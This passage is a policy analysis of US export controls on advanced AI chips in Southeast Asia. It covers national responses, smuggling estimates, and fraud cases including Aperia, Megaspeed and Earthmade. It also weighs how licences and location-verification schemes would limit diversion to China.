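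Singapore's position on foreign export controls is much the same as Malaysia's. It does not consider itself obliged to enforce another country's unilateral measures, but it does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to evade them. After the November 2026 rule, two ministries repeated that they do not condone such evasion and said they were talking to US officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore seems to be seeking special treatment for companies it can vouch for, a category the published rule does not include.

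Thailand was the most accommodating of the four. Its 2019 act on trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction also has a catch-all provision, but the country apparently has no permit specific to AI chips. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that Thailand did not want to be a transhipment hub for US goods going to China and would examine companies more closely, "especially data centers". The Thai news site Posttoday (2026) reported that the Finance Ministry expected some delay in obtaining chips but thought the rule might help put the country's data centres in order.

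The Thai Commerce Ministry stressed that the rule was a licence requirement, not a ban, and that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States. That figure, reported by the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026), understates Thailand's exposure to the rule, because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan and the US controls still apply to servers that arrive from there. The ministry was also seeking talks with Washington about the criteria and exemptions.

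Indonesia has long lacked a comprehensive law on strategic trade, so its officials have fewer powers designed to control it, although the Megaspeed raid shows that ordinary police powers can partly make up for this. The Indonesian government said it was reviewing the US rule and asking industry about its likely effect on operations and investment.

### The American reply

American critics can object that these controls came late and have produced few visible results. Malaysia introduced its permit almost three years after the first US chip controls, and only after the press had reported a threat of restrictions. Sixteen months later, its trade minister could not say who was importing the chips. Customs declarations name the importer, so Malaysia had records to start from, although tariff codes generally do not distinguish Nvidia AI servers from other servers. The government also changed its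 tone on Speedmatrix within three days, which suggests that it was responding more to publicity in Washington than to its own monitoring.

Washington's own record weakens the complaint. Until November 2026, the United States had no destination-based licence requirement for these countries either, apart from a worldwide one that it announced it would not enforce. It did not publish the July 2025 draft. Singapore's authorities said they "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Anwar said on 13 November that Malaysia had received no formal request from the United States or Singapore. Indonesia, which did receive a request, raided the premises.

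On this small amount of evidence, the governments of the region seem willing to act when someone gives them a name, but much less inclined to look for names themselves. That is partly a choice, since Malaysia could have required data centres to identify their customers in 2025 and could still publish its permit figures. But Americans hold most of the names. Nvidia and the server manufacturers know their direct buyers, and BIS will now have licence applications and monthly sales reports. If BIS shares those records, Malaysian customs officers can visit the listed buyers and count the servers. Otherwise, Malaysia will have to build its own register while data centres wait for their chips.

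## The evidence of diversion, and what licences would have stopped

Nobody has counted the advanced AI chips that reach China illegally, and customs records are little help. The best-known figures are estimates of the total reaching China by all routes, and the share that passes through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand is unknown.

### How many chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a research institute in Washington, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, and plausibly a few thousand. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) announced an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Some of the increase is probably real, because the United States tightened its controls in late 2023 and gave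 smugglers more to gain, but some may only reflect better information.

In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist combine public evidence with a probabilistic model, which gives each unknown quantity a range of likely values and calculates a range for the total. They also argue that China has long obtained restricted American technology with few penalties for the people involved, and that Nvidia's chips outperform what Chinese companies can buy legally. Both are good reasons to expect a lot of smuggling, but they don't help determine whether the total is closer to 20,000 chips or 200,000.

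The other widely quoted figure is $1 billion of Nvidia chips in the three months to July 2025. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that chips are getting past the controls. The figure comes from the Financial Times, which examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people who knew of the deals. It can be compared with the CNAS estimate by using a price from a US indictment, described below. The defendant allegedly ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million.

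Price of one server = $7.6 million ÷ 27 ≈ $281,000

Servers for $1 billion ≈ 3,550

Chips, at eight per server ≈ 28,000

A year at that rate would bring in about 114,000 chips, fairly close to the CNAS median. The comparison is rough. The $1 billion may have bought fewer chips, because smuggled servers sell at a premium and newer models cost more, but the newspaper could count only the deals it found. Epoch AI, a research group with a newer estimate, is unsure how much smuggling goes undetected and what share of the chips reported as diverted or missing reached China. The older figures have the same uncertainties.

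Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but a senior official said that chips shipped there accounted for less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to Gao and Hawkins (2025), in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. The two figures can differ because a company can pay from its Singapore office for servers that go straight to another country. The 1% figure is only partly reassuring, because it may leave out servers that pass through Singapore on their way to Malaysia.

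Smuggling estimates also exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Renting them was generally legal until November 2026, so the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market is not evidence of smuggling.

### The Singapore fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore's police, acting on an anonymous tip, charged three men with deceiving the companies that sold them servers. The servers, which came from Dell and Supermicro and probably contained controlled Nvidia chips, had gone through Singapore to Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, said in March that the government did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia.

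Two of the three men were the chief executive and the head of sales of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore companies. Prosecutors brought fuller charges in July 2026, according to Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the two men and Aperia's chief financial officer told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The third man, who controlled the firm Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Supermicro that the firm would keep its servers and lease them out. Prosecutors also charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies. The chief executive allegedly put more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house, according to Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*.

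AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported charges on 13 November against a fifth person in the case. This person held senior posts at two companies that had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips. Five people and six companies now face charges, and no court appears to have reached a verdict.

Convictions would not show that the chips reached China, because prosecutors don't have to trace any servers beyond Malaysia to prove that the defendants lied to the suppliers.

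### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case involves far more money, but neither Singapore nor the United States appears to have charged the company. Megaspeed, formerly 7Road International, grew out of a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. US officials noticed that it was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed to account for.

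Ang reported an allegation that Megaspeed had channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. At the server price used above, that is over 200,000 chips, more than CNAS's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. But a cloud company can supply Chinese customers by sending them servers or renting them computing time, and renting was legal for a company with no Chinese parent. Counting the whole sum as smuggling would be a mistake until investigators establish where the chips are.

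The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On 24 June US agents, accompanied by Singaporean officers, checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The New York Times, however, reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026). The two departments issued their statement a week later, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting.

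Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 and learned of the American one only on the day of the June check, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Servers bought by companies under investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. They needed records from Supermicro, which gave limited cooperation. In February 2026 the police decided that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. The company and six other people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in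 Singapore since the investigation began.

The empty server racks from the Indonesian raid suggest that nobody ever installed the chips there. The racks are probably the most damaging physical evidence publicly known, but they do not show where the chips went. Megaspeed could have stored or installed the chips elsewhere.

Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies named in the order, including Megaspeed, are or will become involved in diversion, but made no finding that they had diverted anything (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Singapore's prime minister confirmed on 24 November that his country was still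 investigating (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

### Prosecutions in the United States

US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration, and several of the cases involve Southeast Asia. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles accused two Chinese nationals of sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In a case unsealed that November, prosecutors alleged that Janford Realtor, a Florida company, was a front for buying chips and sending them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

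The largest recent case that names Malaysia and Singapore involves Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. A prosecutor quoted in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) said its owner "allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries". According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), in 2023 and 2024 the owner and others allegedly bought restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with documents naming permissible users, and then re-exported them to China without licences. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies do not normally buy the servers they carry, so this was an odd source of income for a server dealer.

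A bigger case concerns $2.5 billion of servers and involves a co-founder of Supermicro and two others. Prosecutors say the servers went through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them for China. If that is right, smugglers can also move very large quantities through a place that the November 2026 rule does not list.

Most of this is still unproven. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists eleven defendants, two of whom had pleaded guilty, in four cases that US prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The cases are better evidence of how smugglers work than of how many chips they move, because investigators find the schemes that leave records in the United States, and a scheme run entirely between Taiwan, Malaysia and China might leave very few there.

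The evidence that smugglers use Malaysia and Singapore is strong overall. The evidence on Thailand is thinner, and the public evidence on Indonesia is mainly one raid on one company. None of these cases appears to involve Brazil, the fifth country on the US list.

### Which sales would have needed a licence

Three patterns recur in these cases and in the debate about data centres. The table shows when each would lead to an application under the 2023 headquarters rule, the November 2026 rule and Malaysia's permit.

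| Pattern | Headquarters rule | November 2026 rule | Malaysia's permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False end-user papers, then shipment to China | None for the first sale if the seller believes the papers | Licence for the first sale, unless the buyer is American-owned | Nothing on arrival; notice on departure, at least if the exporter suspects a weapons link |
| Buyer with hidden Chinese control | None unless the seller knows | Licence, whoever owns the buyer | Nothing while the chips stay in Malaysia |
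| Chinese customer renting chips remotely | None if the data centre's owner is not Chinese | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP, if the company knows | Nothing |

The onward shipment to China always needed a US licence, but smugglers do not apply for one. A new requirement can therefore make a difference at the first sale.

If Dell believed in 2024 that Aperia would use its servers, it had no reason to apply for a licence. Under the November 2026 rule it would have to apply, unless Aperia had an American parent. Dell, Supermicro and Asus each knew only about their own sales, but BIS would receive applications from all three and could add up the orders. A typical eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 917 of them would need around 9 megawatts. A company with that much space and power could show BIS a lease and an electricity contract. A licensing officer might have approved Aperia's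 first small order, but Aperia would have found it much harder to explain the servers from 41 transactions.

Earthmade is a harder case, because the exporter was allegedly part of the scheme. The manufacturer was selling to a company in California, which is not an export. Earthmade would have needed a licence to ship to Kuala Lumpur, but it could have lied in the application or not applied. It might also have set up a Malaysian subsidiary and used the exemption for American-owned buyers. The new rule would still have helped customs officers. In 2024 a controlled server on its way to an ordinary Malaysian buyer looked lawful, but today officers can stop such a shipment if it has neither a licence nor a valid exemption. They can only do so if the exporter describes the goods honestly or someone inspects them.

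Malaysia introduced its permit after these shipments, and a smuggler would not have applied for one either. The permit would mainly have given officers a reason to question an exporter whose servers were leaving the country. According to the Earthmade indictment, a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that one shipment had gone to a buyer based in China. Local officials can therefore sometimes learn the destination, though in this case they learned it only after the servers had left.

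A licence requirement shifts the job of judging whether a buyer is secretly under Chinese control from the seller to the US government. Under US guidance, sellers should already follow up warning signs and may not avoid learning inconvenient facts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes stricter checks, in which exporters would search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. Megaspeed's old name was public, but it was hard to decide whether a Chinese parent still controlled the company, and a seller with billions of dollars of orders at stake had a strong incentive to accept a reassuring answer.

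A licence requirement would also have made sales wait for official approval, instead of letting them continue until somebody stopped them. Commerce began to investigate Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia did not put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025, and the Entity List order came 17 months after that. Making sales wait seems to be the best argument for licences in the record, and it holds even if officials are slow and no cleverer than Nvidia's compliance staff. The drawback is that an honest buyer under suspicion has to wait just as long.

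Remote rental is different because the chips stay where the seller said they would be. The new US rule can require a licence for such a rental, and the application would show officials how much computing power the operator planned to provide and to whom. But this part of the rule depends on what the company knows, which was also the weakness of the headquarters rule. A Chinese developer could rent through a front company in Singapore, and the operator would not apply for a licence if it had no reason to suspect this. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could compare a cloud company's capacity with what it provides to each customer. They rate this method as moderately effective, and it is not yet used for export controls.

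### Finding out where the chips are

An approved application records where the buyer promised to put the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of export document checks as low, because people can forge papers and hide behind obscure companies. They rate visits to data centres much more highly, but visits need many staff, and inspectors can be fooled too. In the Supermicro case the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers with copied labels in place of equipment that had already gone to China, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

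Avellar and Grunewald also propose a cheaper test. An official would pick a chip at random from a register and ask its owner to send it to the nearest US embassy within a day or two. An owner whose chips had been diverted to China would struggle to meet the deadline. They suggest starting in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The burden on honest operators would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. But BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

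The chips could also be used to check their own location. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each 100 kilometres between server and chip adds at least 1 millisecond to the round trip. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip over fibre between them takes at least 25 milliseconds. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen.

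A slow reply is harder to interpret, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. The tester has to set a time limit that honest chips can meet, and a smuggler can hide within whatever slack this leaves. Rajaraman and colleagues express the distance that a smuggler can hide as

d = c × (T − T_min) ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light in fibre, T is the time limit and T_min is the fastest honest reply. In their simulation of an ordinary 5G mobile network the slack was about 39 milliseconds, which gives roughly 3,900 kilometres, more than enough to hide a chip in Shenzhen. Their own design puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package and cuts the slack to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. It exists only in simulation, and it would do nothing for the chips that data centres already own. Data centres generally have steadier wired connections than a mobile network, so a simpler system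 may work well enough there.

Nvidia is developing software of this kind, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Installation is optional, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that operators can also remove the software. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a delay-based system would cost under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, far less than the chips are worth. Such a system works only once a data centre has connected the chips, so it cannot find servers that disappear from a warehouse. If a chip stopped responding, officials would at least have a reason to visit. None of this would reveal that a Chinese customer was renting the chip.

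The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald published their paper that September. BIS can already make location checks a condition of any licence it grants. The act could make the most difference at the American-owned data centres in Southeast Asia that need no licence, because BIS cannot impose checks on them this way.
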